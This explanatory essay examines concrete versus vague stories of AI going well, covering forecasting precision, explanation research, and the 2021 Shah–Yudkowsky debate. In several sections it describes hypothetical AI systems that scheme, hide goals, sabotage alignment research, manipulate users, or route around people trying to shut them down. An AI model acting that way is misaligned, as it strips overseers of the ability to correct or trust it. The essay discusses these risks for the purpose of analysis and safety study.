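# Asking for Concrete Stories of How Advanced AI Could Go Well, and the Referee Who Flags Vague Claims

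## What counts as a concrete story of AI going well?

A success story, in debates about advanced artificial intelligence, is an account of how the development of AI reaches a good outcome, told as a sequence of events. Somebody builds something, other people respond, and some number of steps later the world is in good shape. People who expect AI to go well often have no such account ready, and those who doubt them sometimes ask for one. Some discussions also include a referee, a participant who takes no side on the question and flags claims that are too vague to assess. (A moderator manages turns, time and topics, and may or may not do the referee's job as well.)

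The debate is mostly about AI that matches or exceeds human ability. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Definitions vary, so two people can both accept "we will have AGI by 2030" and expect quite different things. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that more than 100 experts worked on, set the bar at equalling or surpassing humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set it at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. On their scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023 scores 27% and its GPT-5 of 2025 scores 57%. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) finds no agreed definition, and cites speculation by Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, that some commercial models have already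 reached a kind of AGI.

Superintelligence is AI much more capable than the best people in nearly every field. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report, uses a stricter definition: a system more capable than large organisations of humans.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. This is hard because developers train modern systems on data and feedback and cannot fully predict what the systems will learn. Bengio and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned a goal that fit its training but that nobody had intended.

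A confused coin-collector does no harm. The worry is that a far more capable system with a wrong goal could hide that goal, resist correction and end up outside anyone's control. Experts disagree about how likely this is, and Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to differing views of what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds such scenarios only weakly plausible, but still recommends watching for the abilities that would make them possible. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that by 2100 an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, if AI progresses slowly up to 2030. The median estimate was 10%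 if AI progresses rapidly.

Solving alignment would not be enough for AI to go well either. *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025) accepts that people can build AIs that follow instructions and report honestly on what they do, but denies that this guarantees a good outcome. For example, an obedient superintelligence could be aligned with a dictator.

### Hopes, goals, plans and forecasts

A success story has to describe the steps that lead to a good outcome, including what competing companies, governments and the AI systems themselves do, because any of them could prevent that outcome. Many optimistic statements don't do this. "The labs will figure it out" is a hope and contains no steps. "Superintelligence must stay under human control" is a goal, which names a condition the future should meet but not how to meet it. A plan contains steps, but only those of whoever holds it. Even a fifty-page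 company safety plan may leave out what competitors do in the meantime. A forecast gives the probability of a result. "There is a 90% chance that humanity is fine in 2100" may be a sound forecast, but it doesn't describe what happens between now and then.

A concrete story of AI going well is a kind of scenario, a dated or ordered description of one possible future, good or bad. A scenario explains the events it lists if it gives the mechanism by which each step causes the next. On LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of this debate, the entry *AI Success Models* defines success models as proposed paths to a win through aligned AI. It contrasts them with threat models, which are stories of how AI leads to major problems, and describes the paths proposed so far as high-level overviews.

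Someone who asks for a concrete story of AI going well is mostly asking for the path from today to a good outcome. Descriptions of a pleasant end state cause the most confusion because they can be very detailed and still leave out that path. For example, somebody may describe the year 2060 down to the length of the working week and never mention how anyone got there.

Some writers leave the end state open on purpose. Will MacAskill, in an essay for the research group Forethought, complains that almost no one has offered a positive vision of what comes after superintelligence. MacAskill proposes "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society is well placed to reach one of the best futures open to it, without having to decide beforehand which future that is. The forum post *What does success look like* gives reasons for such caution: descriptions of utopia often carry hidden claims about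 what is good for people, and a process, such as getting AIs to align future AIs, is in some ways easier to describe than an end goal. In 2024, by contrast, Corin Katzke and Justin Bullock urged people who work on AI governance to state a "theory of victory", which describes both an end state in which AI's threat to human survival is negligible and a strategy for reaching it. Their argument is now course reading in BlueDot's *Visions of Victory*.

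The teller of a story may be making an existence claim, that some workable path exists, or a forecast of what will probably happen. Suppose Ana thinks no route to safe superintelligence exists, and Ben answers with a story in which the United States and China agree in 2028 to inspect each other's data centres. "They never will" is a fair reply if Ben meant a forecast. If he meant only that a route exists, Ana has to show something stronger, for instance that inspectors could not detect a secret training run even with both governments willing. The existence claim is easier to defend but less useful, because a workable path helps only if people take it.

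Collections of stories usually serve as claims that a path to a good outcome exists. In 2022, Hobbhahn, Räuker and colleagues sorted theirs by what the world might be like. In one scenario alignment is easy, in another the developers get lucky with the first AI, and in a third alignment is hard but people solve it by combining technical work with governance. These cannot all come true. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* (existential risk) treats scenarios as preparation for forecasting, because they help identify the right questions to forecast. A strategy will probably work in only some of the scenarios, so somebody has to judge which are more likely.

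### One claim at three levels of detail

A claim is concrete if a listener could tell whether it had come true, or point to the step that would fail. A vague claim is compatible with so many outcomes that nobody can check it or argue against it. Most claims lie somewhere in between and can be made more concrete. One common optimistic example is "AI will help us align AI."

This sentence is too vague for a critic to do much with. It covers both a company whose engineers use a chatbot to tidy up their test code and a world in which humans hand the whole problem to machines they can no longer understand. It would even be true in many futures that end terribly, because AI could help but not enough.

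The version below names the actors, the technique and the order of events. The story and its company, Larch, are invented, but the outline comes from a plan that *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sets out in order to criticise it.

1. In 2027 Larch builds an AI agent, A0, that can do the everyday work of alignment research, such as writing code, running experiments and designing tests. Larch's staff check that A0 is not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.
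2. Two hundred researchers and several thousand copies of A0 study the next model, A1, which is only slightly more capable. They test its honesty, try to provoke it into misbehaving, and examine its internal workings.
3. From this evidence they estimate the probability that A1 is scheming. If the estimate is below 1%, A1 joins the workforce and helps to examine A2.
4. The cycle repeats. Once the agents outperform the staff at every alignment task, the staff hand over primary responsibility for the research.
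5. Throughout, the government holds Larch's two rivals to the same 1% rule through a licence, so that Larch can afford the months that each cycle takes.

A critic can now object to a specific step. If the check on A0 was wrong, A0 can sabotage everything that comes after. Or the whole workforce may fail to find a way of aligning A1, in which case Larch at least knows that it failed. Bowkis and colleagues mention both dangers but concentrate on a third, in which there is no sabotage and the estimate in step 3 is low but wrong. That estimate rests on judgements that humans make badly, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Training on human feedback also pushes the agents towards research that looks correct to human reviewers, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. The evidence may also overlap. If ten papers each suggest that A1 is safe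 but all rely on the same assumption about how models work, they provide much weaker evidence than ten independent papers would.

Nobody could have raised these objections to the bare sentence or tested it against evidence. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) supports step 2, but it covers ten alignment failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, and it does not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. It provides much less support for step 3, which is difficult because it requires judgement. A critic can also notice that the five steps do not mention who gives the final model its orders.

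The most detailed version keeps the same steps and adds, for each, a sign by which people could see it failing.

| Step | Sign that the step is failing |
|---|---|
| 1. A0 is not scheming | Larch deliberately trains some copies of A0 to scheme, and testers who do not know which ones miss more than one in twenty |
| 2. The research on A1 is sound | A separate team has agents hide errors in the research, and reviewers miss more than a tenth of them |
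| 3. The estimate is right | Outside researchers overturn one assumption behind the evidence, and the estimate jumps from below 1% to above 10% |
| 4. The agents are fit to take over | Working from the notes of a finished project whose results they have never seen, the agents go wrong more often than human researchers do |
| 5. Rivals keep to the rule | A rival releases a model without an estimate and keeps its licence |

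The tests that use hidden errors and finished projects are adapted from experiments that Bowkis and colleagues propose. The two sides can use the table to agree on thresholds in advance, bet on them, and check the results in 2028. A critic can accept a test but reject its threshold. For example, a check that misses one schemer in twenty is a poor check if a single schemer can spoil the research. A critic can also argue that a test would not detect the failure of its step. Errors that an agent hides on request may look nothing like the errors it makes unprompted, some of which, according to Bowkis and colleagues, will not resemble human mistakes.

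The third row is the weakest. Larch cannot test its estimate by putting A1 where it could do serious harm and watching what happens, so the sign in the table reveals only the faulty assumptions that somebody thought to examine. No row in the table would reveal a mistake that shows no trace until A1 is at work. Larch's defenders may have no answer to that yet. The one-line version had the same gap, but nobody could see it.

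### Wei Dai's list of 2019

Researchers who said they were working towards safe AI did not always mean the same thing by it. In 2019 Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime writer on AI risk, tried to separate the outcomes they had in mind by posting a list of the success stories Dai had heard over the years. Dai credited this use of "success story" to Rohin Shah, the researcher whom Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist, later asked for a concrete plan. Dai rated the five stories on several scales, and the two right-hand columns below show the ratings on two of those scales.

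| Story | What happens | Lead over rival AIs it requires | Assumes strong global coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Singleton | An autonomous, superhuman AI takes over the world and runs it according to human values | High | No |
| Pivotal Tool | People use an AI for one limited but decisive act, after which it stops and waits for instructions | High | No |
| Corrigible Contender | An AI that acts on its users' short-term preferences holds its own against rival AIs, unaligned ones included | None | No |
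| Interim Quality-of-Life Improver | World powers limit AI while researchers work on safety, and modest, relatively safe AIs improve people's lives in the meantime | None | Yes |
| Research Assistant | A project that is ahead builds AIs to speed up its research and so widens its lead | Low | No |

The stories on the list conflict. Two people could agree that safety research is going well while one hopes for a machine that runs the world and the other for a treaty that prevents such a machine, at least for now. The list was useful mainly for exposing this kind of disagreement. Its entries are sketches, closer to "AI will help us align AI" than to the five steps at Larch. They include no dates or named actors, and little explanation of why one event would lead to the next. Readers at the time asked whether a story was supposed to cover who deploys the AI and how, and one suggested adding detail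 to the entries.

The list records what people hoped for in 2019, and some of it has held up better than the rest. Research Assistant is now mainstream, and Bowkis and colleagues call using AI agents to automate alignment research a leading proposal. They worry about undetected errors, which is hard to reconcile with Dai's rating of the story's safety problems as low in difficulty. Dai also presented Research Assistant as a way to reach one of the other, more definitive stories, without saying which.

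## Why is general optimism about AI hard to evaluate?

Suppose Carla says, "People will deal with the problems of AI as they come up." Plenty of thoughtful people believe something like this, and they may be right. The argument against leaving it there has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many different futures would fit the sentence, including some terrible ones.
2. The words "deal with" may stand in for a step that nobody has worked out.
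3. Carla and her listener may picture different things.
4. So it means little that Carla accepts the sentence, or that someone else rejects it.

Yudkowsky has made a version of this argument, but an optimist could accept all of it. At most, it shows that Carla hasn't given good reasons yet, not that she has none or that AI will go badly.

### One sentence, many futures

Carla could look back in 2040 on any of three outcomes and say that people had dealt with the problem. In the first, a hospital's AI starts misreading scans in 2031, a regulator withdraws it within a week, and the manufacturer pays compensation. In the second, AI agents knock out most of Europe's power grid for a month, tens of thousands of people die, and governments then agree on rules that work. In the third, a few companies come to own nearly everything, and everyone else gets a monthly payment.

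Carla's claim would be wrong if AI killed everyone or took away people's ability to correct mistakes. But nothing before that point would count against it, and afterwards it would be too late to learn from the error.

Even people who make fairly clear predictions find ways to defend them after they fail. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) describes two classic defences, that the event almost happened and that it will happen eventually. It proposes a contest in which people put probabilities on well-defined events and somebody keeps score. Losers can still explain their losses away, but this gets harder with each round. Carla doesn't need either defence, because she never named an event that could fail to happen.

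However, many general claims about AI can be checked without a story. "Each generation of models deceives its testers less often than the last" describes a trend, which anyone with the test results can check. "Most technologies that people expected to cause a catastrophe did not" is a base rate, meaning how often something happened in similar past cases. "Companies lose customers when their products do harm" describes an economic incentive, which an economist could test using sales after product recalls. None of these claims includes a named actor or a sequence of events, but all of them are more useful than Carla's sentence.

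People sensibly rely on this kind of evidence all the time. It is reasonable to expect bread in Paris tomorrow, even though nobody can say which lorries will bring it, because the city has had bread nearly every day for a very long time and bakers earn their living by providing it.

A person can have good grounds for optimism without a concrete story, but these grounds need extra assumptions before they support optimism about superintelligence. The trend in deception has to continue after models learn to tell a test from real use. The base rate depends on which technologies count as similar, and nobody would be alive to record one that wiped out humanity. The incentive works for harms that customers notice in time to go elsewhere.

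All of these are assumptions about causes, so defending them requires explaining some of the mechanism, though not the whole story. Someone who relies on the trend should be able to say why it would continue as models get smarter, but doesn't have to say what the Chinese government does in 2029.

### What people mean by the same words

In a March 1951 estimate, American intelligence agencies concluded that a Soviet-bloc invasion of Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, recalled in his essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, whose staff had understood the odds to be a good deal lower.

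Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed to the wording what odds they had in mind. One said about 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest were in between.

The misunderstanding between the board and its readers is perhaps to be expected. The misunderstanding within the board is worse, because its members were specialists who had reviewed the text together and all accepted it. They would have said they agreed, even though some thought an attack unlikely and others thought it very likely.

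This is only one episode, and Kent recounted it more than a decade later. People also agree more on the meaning of some terms than on "serious possibility". Wark's survey of how analysts used such terms, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement about "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

Kent's remedy was a table that tied words to numbers. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6. Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", resisted, and one of them thought such definitions gave language a bogus precision. Kent admitted, and deplored, that the poets were right about many readers, who will take away only a general impression however carefully the writer chooses the words.

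Kent let analysts call something important "possible", with no adjective attached, when they could not estimate its likelihood. An optimist about AI can likewise honestly say, "It is possible that this goes well, and I can't give odds." "There's a good chance" sounds more informative but leaves the listener to guess the number.

The numbers might still be false precision, and people might lose nothing by staying with words. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested this on 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015. Each forecast was a percentage answer to one of 380 geopolitical questions, such as "Will North Korea detonate a nuclear bomb before this date?" The study made the forecasts vaguer by dividing the scale from 0 to 100% into a few equal bins and moving each forecast to the middle of its bin, then measured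 how much accuracy suffered.

Seven bins roughly match a scale of phrases such as "unlikely" and "very likely", and three bins match low, moderate and high confidence. With two bins, a forecaster can say only that something will probably happen or probably won't.

They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared gap between the forecast and the result, with the result counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If a forecaster gives 95% to an event that then happens, the score is 0.05 squared, or 0.0025. Rounding to two bins changes the forecast to 75% and the score to 0.0625, which is 25 times as bad. If the event doesn't happen, rounding improves the score, because 75% was less wrong than 95%. Rounding therefore worsens the score most when the forecaster was right to be confident.

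The table shows how much the error grew on the median question. Superforecasters are the 2% of participants who did best in a given year.

| Forecasters | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained people working in groups | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

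Ordinary forecasters would have done nearly as well with terms like "likely" and "very likely" as with percentages. Very coarse language made everyone's forecasts less accurate, especially those of the best forecasters. So if some leading AI researchers have unusually good judgement, asking whether they are optimistic and recording only a yes or no loses much of the information in that judgement.

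Friedman and colleagues note that their participants were volunteers who all answered in percentages, so no group used words instead. Participants made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and the researchers say they can't draw conclusions from their data about forecasts that run for several years. Nobody has shown that people can usefully distinguish a 70% from an 80% chance that AI goes well by 2100.

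The forecasts in these studies were vague only about the odds, but "AI will go well" is also vague about the event. Kent's colleagues knew what an invasion of Yugoslavia was, and the tournament's organisers wrote each question so that a judge could settle it. If Carla says she is 90% sure that AI will go well, her listener still doesn't know what outcome she is 90% sure of.

Polls that ask about AI in general terms are hard to interpret. *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI* (2025), an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, compares two. In one, 56% of AI experts predicted that AI would have positive effects on society. In the other, 232 scientists were surveyed, and concern about the use of generative AI in daily life outweighed excitement by nearly three to one. Schneier and Sanders conclude that the wider scientific community does not share the experts' optimism.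 They may be right, but the same person could give both answers. A cancer researcher might expect AI's medical benefits to outweigh its harms and still worry about what chatbots are doing to her teenage son.

The Forecasting Research Institute's question about an AI catastrophe specifies the death toll and the period, which leaves much less room for interpretation. Two experts who give different odds are therefore disagreeing about the same thing.

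Vague answers can still carry some information. If a pollster asked the same experts the same question every year, and the share of optimists fell from 56% to 20%, something would have changed, though the poll wouldn't show what.

A clear definition and a number would fix most of this without a story. Carla could bet that AI will cause fewer than 10,000 deaths by 2050, and she wouldn't have to explain how the world gets there. But everyone would have to wait until 2050 to find out who was right, and by then the answer would be of little use for deciding what to do about AI. A story has steps that can be checked earlier. If Carla's story requires a licensing law by 2028 and there isn't one, she and her critics can start arguing about it then.

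### Phrases that cover a missing step

"Scalable oversight will keep superintelligence under control" sounds more technical than anything Carla said. Scalable oversight is the field's name for methods people could use to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. If we replace the term with its definition, the sentence becomes "Methods for supervising very capable AI will let us control very capable AI." The speaker may know several such methods and have good reasons to think that one will work, but hasn't stated any of them.

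Francisco Cruz and Tania Lombrozo studied how people react to sentences like this in other sciences. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025), they report nine experiments in which 6,698 non-experts rated explanations with and without technical terms. Some of the explanations were circular. One explained why certain sweets give off sparks when crushed by saying only that crushing them can result in visible light. People found this answer more satisfying when it also mentioned colliding "charged leptons" and "electromagnetic waves", although it explained no more. The average rating rose from about 2.8 to 3.5.

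People noticed the gap in the plain explanation, but when technical terms were added, they assumed the terms filled it. Invented words had the same effect, so readers cannot have learned anything from the terms' content. Adding jargon did not make an explanation more satisfying if the explanation already gave the steps between cause and effect.

These people were judging chemistry and medicine, so it is a guess that "scalable oversight" affects readers in the same way. The guess is plausible, since most people who hear optimistic claims about AI are not specialists either. The finding about complete explanations matters just as much. Technical terms often abbreviate work that somebody has done, and a listener can't tell from the phrase alone whether it stands for that work or hides a missing explanation.

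Asking questions helps people evaluate explanations that contain jargon. In one experiment, jargon gave circular explanations less of an advantage after people tried to answer a follow-up question that the explanation gave them no way to answer. In another, the advantage shrank after people tried to write their own explanation. A listener who hears "scalable oversight" can ask who supervises what and how the supervisor would notice a lie, and a speaker with a method in mind will have something to say in reply.

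### What happens when people have to explain how

Psychologists have studied this request for a mechanism since 2002, when Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published their work on the "illusion of explanatory depth". *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's account, and rated their understanding again.

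The ratings fell once people had tried to explain. Most had believed that they understood these things better than they did. The effect is robust for devices: Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total. (In a preregistered study, the researchers commit to their methods and predictions in advance.)

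One likely cause is that people mistake knowing what a thing does for knowing how it does it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that English doesn't clearly separate the two. Someone who asks "How does this work?" about a wireless speaker usually wants to know which button to press, not how radio waves work. People could make the same mistake about AI. They may know that a safety regulator is supposed to stop dangerous models, and feel that they therefore know how it would do so.

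Rozenblit and Keil also found that people overrated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, procedures such as cooking pasta, or the plots of films. If this carries over to success stories about AI, someone who can retell a story in which a company builds AI researchers, they solve alignment, and everyone gets rich may wrongly believe they can also explain how the AI researchers solve alignment. Telling the events in order is therefore a poor test of whether someone understands what connects them.

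Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) reported in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* that people hold their opinions less fiercely after discovering that they understand less than they thought. The researchers asked 198 Americans about six policies, including a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. Each participant then explained, step by step, how two of the policies would work. Participants' average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale.

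Opinions also became more moderate. The researchers measured how far each person's opinion was from the neutral midpoint, on a scale from 0 to 3. Among people who gave their opinions both before and after explaining, the average distance fell from 1.41 to 1.28. Others gave their opinions only after explaining, so they had no earlier answer to adjust, and their average was 1.19.

In a second experiment, with 112 people, one group explained how policies work and another listed reasons for their own position. Only the explainers became more moderate. A reason can be a value or a rule ("people should keep what they earn"), so people can give one without knowing how a policy works. In a third experiment, 92 people each received a 20-cent bonus that they could give to a campaign group. Among people with the strongest opinions, the explainers were less likely to donate than those who had listed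 reasons.

The result, which seemed to offer an easy cure for polarisation, has not held up. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and then 405 people, and ran a new version of the third with 343. All three studies were preregistered, and their samples were roughly three or more times as large as the originals. Participants again said they understood the policies less after trying to explain them, but their opinions were as extreme as before.

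FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, a record of attempts to repeat the original study, lists one other failed attempt, by Walker and colleagues in 2023. In their study, people who had explained their understanding of a policy held more extreme positions.

The effect on felt understanding has replicated, but the effect on attitudes has not. Optimists who are asked for mechanisms will probably say that the matter is more complicated than they thought, and stay optimistic. Listing reasons may even strengthen their optimism, since Crawford and Ruscio confirmed the older finding that people who justify a belief come to hold it more strongly. In ordinary conversation, "Why are you optimistic?" is similar to "How would it go well?", but it invites this kind of justification.

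The drop in felt understanding is also less informative than it looks. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), people rated how well they understood several things, explained one, and then rated them all again. Those who had struggled to explain a zipper also reported knowing less about how snow forms, so the attempt apparently shook their confidence in general. If Carla tries to explain how regulators would catch a dangerous model and ends up less confident, this doesn't show that the regulators were the weak point.

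Carla's failure to explain how today's AI leads to a safe superintelligence also doesn't show that no explanation exists, because she may simply be the wrong person to ask. Most people can't explain how a zipper works, but an engineer can, and what matters is whether anyone can. The closest equivalent to the engineer here would be the head of safety research at a leading laboratory. If that person had no mechanism to offer, it would be much stronger evidence of a gap.

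The best reason to ask for a mechanism is therefore that other people can inspect the answer. Once Carla has written down five steps, others can check them, including people who know more than she does. It doesn't matter much whether she changes her mind or how confident she feels. The psychology experiments provide little evidence about this benefit because they measured the people giving the explanations, and readers could gain the most from them.

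### Two optimistic texts

The most famous optimistic essay about AI is *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published in October 2024. It is far more specific than Carla's claims. Amodei argues that powerful AI could compress a century of scientific and social progress into the five to ten years after it is developed. The essay covers biology, neuroscience, economic development, governance and human meaning. Amodei says AI could help cure most diseases, treat mental illness and speed up growth in poor countries, but that sharing the benefits fairly will take deliberate effort.

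Much of this is debatable. A biologist can object that clinical trials take years no matter how well a drug is designed, and Amodei discusses such bottlenecks. The essay also describes part of the path to a good outcome. Amodei sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy by itself, and he proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a lead by securing the supply of chips and keeping them from rivals.

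The essay's largest omission is alignment. It describes a world in which everything goes right, and it assumes from the start that AI is aligned. A reader convinced by its claims about medicine will have learned a good deal about what aligned AI could do, but very little about whether anyone will manage to align it.

EDRM's *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'*, an admiring commentary, quotes Amodei's reason for writing the essay, which is that people need a "genuinely inspiring vision of the future" as well as a plan for fighting fires, because fear alone does not motivate them enough. The steps the essay leaves out are not a fault given that purpose, but they become one when somebody cites it as evidence that AI will probably go well. The essay supports the conditional claim that the gains could be enormous if developers solve alignment and governments behave tolerably,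 which many pessimists would accept.

In January 2026 Amodei published a sequel about the dangers. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), it was meant to jar people and start a public debate, and Amodei still expressed optimism that humans will get through the transition. Taken alone, that optimism is about as general as Carla's. How much it should reassure anyone depends on what responses to particular dangers Amodei can offer to support it.

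Schneier and Sanders are optimistic in a different way. Their essay points to things people already do with AI, such as translating neglected languages, helping citizens deliberate about policy, and predicting protein structures, and hardly discusses the future of superhuman AI. Readers can check how well each of these existing uses works. Schneier and Sanders then call on scientists to reform the AI industry, document harmful uses, use AI responsibly, and prepare institutions for its effects. They do not explain how scientists would get the companies to accept reform, or what happens if the companies refuse.

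The aim is to keep scientists from writing AI off as a lost cause and leaving its direction to others. A vague goal helps with this because people who disagree on specifics can support it. For example, a call to reform the AI industry can unite people who want every model to be free for anyone to download with people who want to ban such releases. They can campaign together for a long time, but they will have to confront their disagreement when someone drafts the law.

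## What happened when Eliezer Yudkowsky asked Rohin Shah for a concrete plan?

Yudkowsky made his version of the argument against vague optimism in a group chat in November 2021, where an optimist, Rohin Shah, could answer him. Shah worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and wrote a newsletter summarising alignment research. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that hosted the chat as part of a series, the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. MIRI deliberately left the transcripts raw, and it dates this one to 6–14 November. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, the last log of the series, appeared on LessWrong on 28 February 2022 and on MIRI's blog in early March.

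Yudkowsky thought the situation was close to hopeless. He believed the field had made almost no progress on alignment and that success would now take a "miracle", by which he meant something he could not foresee. Shah agreed that an AI able to change the world on purpose would have to plan around obstacles, and that such planning is dangerous if it serves a bad goal. But he thought partial measures might keep AI safe long enough to matter. He also saw a real chance that training would produce an acceptable goal without much special effort, and he expected people to coordinate to avoid some of the worst risks.

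### The earlier debate with Richard Ngo

In September 2021 Yudkowsky had debated Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, about "pivotal acts", which are actions that would stop any later AI from destroying the world. Yudkowsky argued that an AI capable of such an act must search through possible courses of action and choose those that reach a goal despite obstacles, which he called consequentialism. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, compared a plan found this way to a laser that refocuses itself to get through fog. In his comparison, people who try to shut the AI down are another obstacle, and the plan will tend to get around them too.

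Ngo suggested that an AI might do alignment research without making long-term plans in the real world, or might write plans and leave people to carry them out. Yudkowsky replied that the plan itself is the danger. If it serves a bad goal and nobody understands it, people could cause their own extinction by carrying it out.

Ngo also complained that Yudkowsky was being vague. He could not tell whether "consequentialism" was defined well enough to predict anything, so he asked for impressive predictions that Yudkowsky's theory had made in advance. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong test for that kind of idea.

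Shah then summarised the debate for his newsletter and sent both men a draft. He wrote that he wished they had spent more time on whether narrow AI could do alignment research better than people can, because a lot seemed to depend on it. Yudkowsky responded to that sentence.

### Yudkowsky's thesis about abstraction

According to Yudkowsky, optimists' descriptions stay abstract because they become much more obviously wrong as soon as anyone adds actual plans or events.

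His example was an AGI that "just helps humans". When somebody asks how powerful it is, the optimist briefly imagines an AI that provides complete recipes for protein factories that build microscopic machines, and answers that it is extremely powerful. When somebody asks how safe it is, the optimist imagines an AI that gives a mathematician a hint about a proof, and answers that it is extremely safe. Nobody notices that these are two different AIs, because nobody has written down a description of either.

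The first picture looks less hopeful once the details are filled in. The recipe might run to megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms. This detail shows why the machines would be useful, but also why no human could check what all the instructions were for.

Yudkowsky asked Shah to describe concretely how a safely narrow AI could help with alignment research. He predicted that people would think of hints for mathematicians and expect him to call them useless, then think of microscopic machines and expect him to call those unsafe, and then look for something abstract to say instead.

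### Shah's first answer: AI that explains other AI

Shah did not think this described him. He also said that stories of doom lacked just as much detail, particularly about how people build the superintelligence and why it ends up with a bad goal. He expected Yudkowsky to reject whatever he offered, but offered something anyway.

His ideas were mostly about transparency, the attempt to find out what goes on inside an AI. A trained neural network is an enormous collection of numbers that no one wrote by hand and no one can simply read. Shah suggested that AI assistants could do three things about this:

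- An assistant examines a network, runs experiments on it, and gives its parts names that people understand. A name might be a phrase, a picture or a paragraph. People can then trace how the parts work together.
- An assistant goes further and rewrites the network as a readable computer program.
- An assistant searches for inputs that would make the network do something people would rate as bad. Developers train the network on those inputs, or use them to test their other safety methods.

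Shah thought none of this required an AI that was especially general or made long-term plans. He also mentioned help with literature reviews, though he doubted Yudkowsky was asking about that. Yudkowsky replied that if literature reviews could save the world, people should already be trying to spend $50 million on them.

His objection to the transparency ideas was more serious. He could think of endless ideas like these himself, and at the usual success rate of 5%, testing 60 of them might produce three that worked. Suppose they do work. The developers then have better evidence that their AI is planning to kill them, but they still can't make it stop. Shah pointed out that the third idea does change the AI, because developers retrain it on the inputs that the assistant finds. He could suggest more methods of that kind, he said, but he expected Yudkowsky to call them tricks with loss functions.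 (A loss function is the measure of error that training tries to reduce.)

Yudkowsky then separated three things that "AIs helping us with alignment" might mean. The first was AIs so brilliant that they hand us a textbook from the future, which he considered powerful enough to save the world but also lethal. The second was help with literature reviews, which is safe but far too weak. The third was clever training methods for getting readable descriptions out of neural networks. He said that had always been the plan, and he didn't expect it to be enough.

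Shah said he meant the last of these. He agreed that it was useful to tell them apart, but found it revealing that he and Yudkowsky had not been disagreeing about this. He thought they disagreed about how hard it is to align a network whose workings nobody understands.

The request for detail was useful, but Yudkowsky's prediction was wrong about Shah, who chose one meaning, kept to it and remained hopeful. The phrase had been ambiguous, though, and it was the same one that needed so much explanation in the story of Larch. The concrete version was also much more modest than the phrase suggests, since someone who heard only that AIs would help with alignment could easily have imagined the textbook.

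### Training on safe tasks

Shah next asked for a concrete story of doom, and Yudkowsky told one about a scaled-up version of MuZero, a DeepMind system that had learned to play board games and video games. In the story, researchers also train it on text, puzzles and robots, and it begins trying to manipulate people. Shah interrupted to ask why. Yudkowsky answered that the system had learned to plan around people much as it had learned to plan around opponents in games. He said DeepMind might notice the warning sign but could only suppress it, because no real fix was available, and meanwhile AGI would keep getting easier for others to build.

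Shah asked why developers couldn't train an AI on a wide range of situations to do what a human would call the right thing. Yudkowsky asked for an example of one situation and how the human would label it. Shah made one up on the spot, in which the AI sees a tweet, email or message and writes a reply, which the user then rates. Yudkowsky checked that this AI would not be clever enough to manipulate the user through its replies, and Shah agreed to assume so.

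That gave Yudkowsky a definite step to criticize. The AI learns good behaviour on tasks that are safe because it is weak, but a pivotal act is nothing like answering email. He expected the AI's planning skill to carry over to the new task, but not its willingness to accept correction. Shah agreed there was no particular reason to expect the method to be safe, but he saw no strong reason to expect disaster either, since the AI might pick up the right idea from the easy tasks alone. He presented the method as part of a scenario he couldn't prove unsafe, rather than a plan he trusted.

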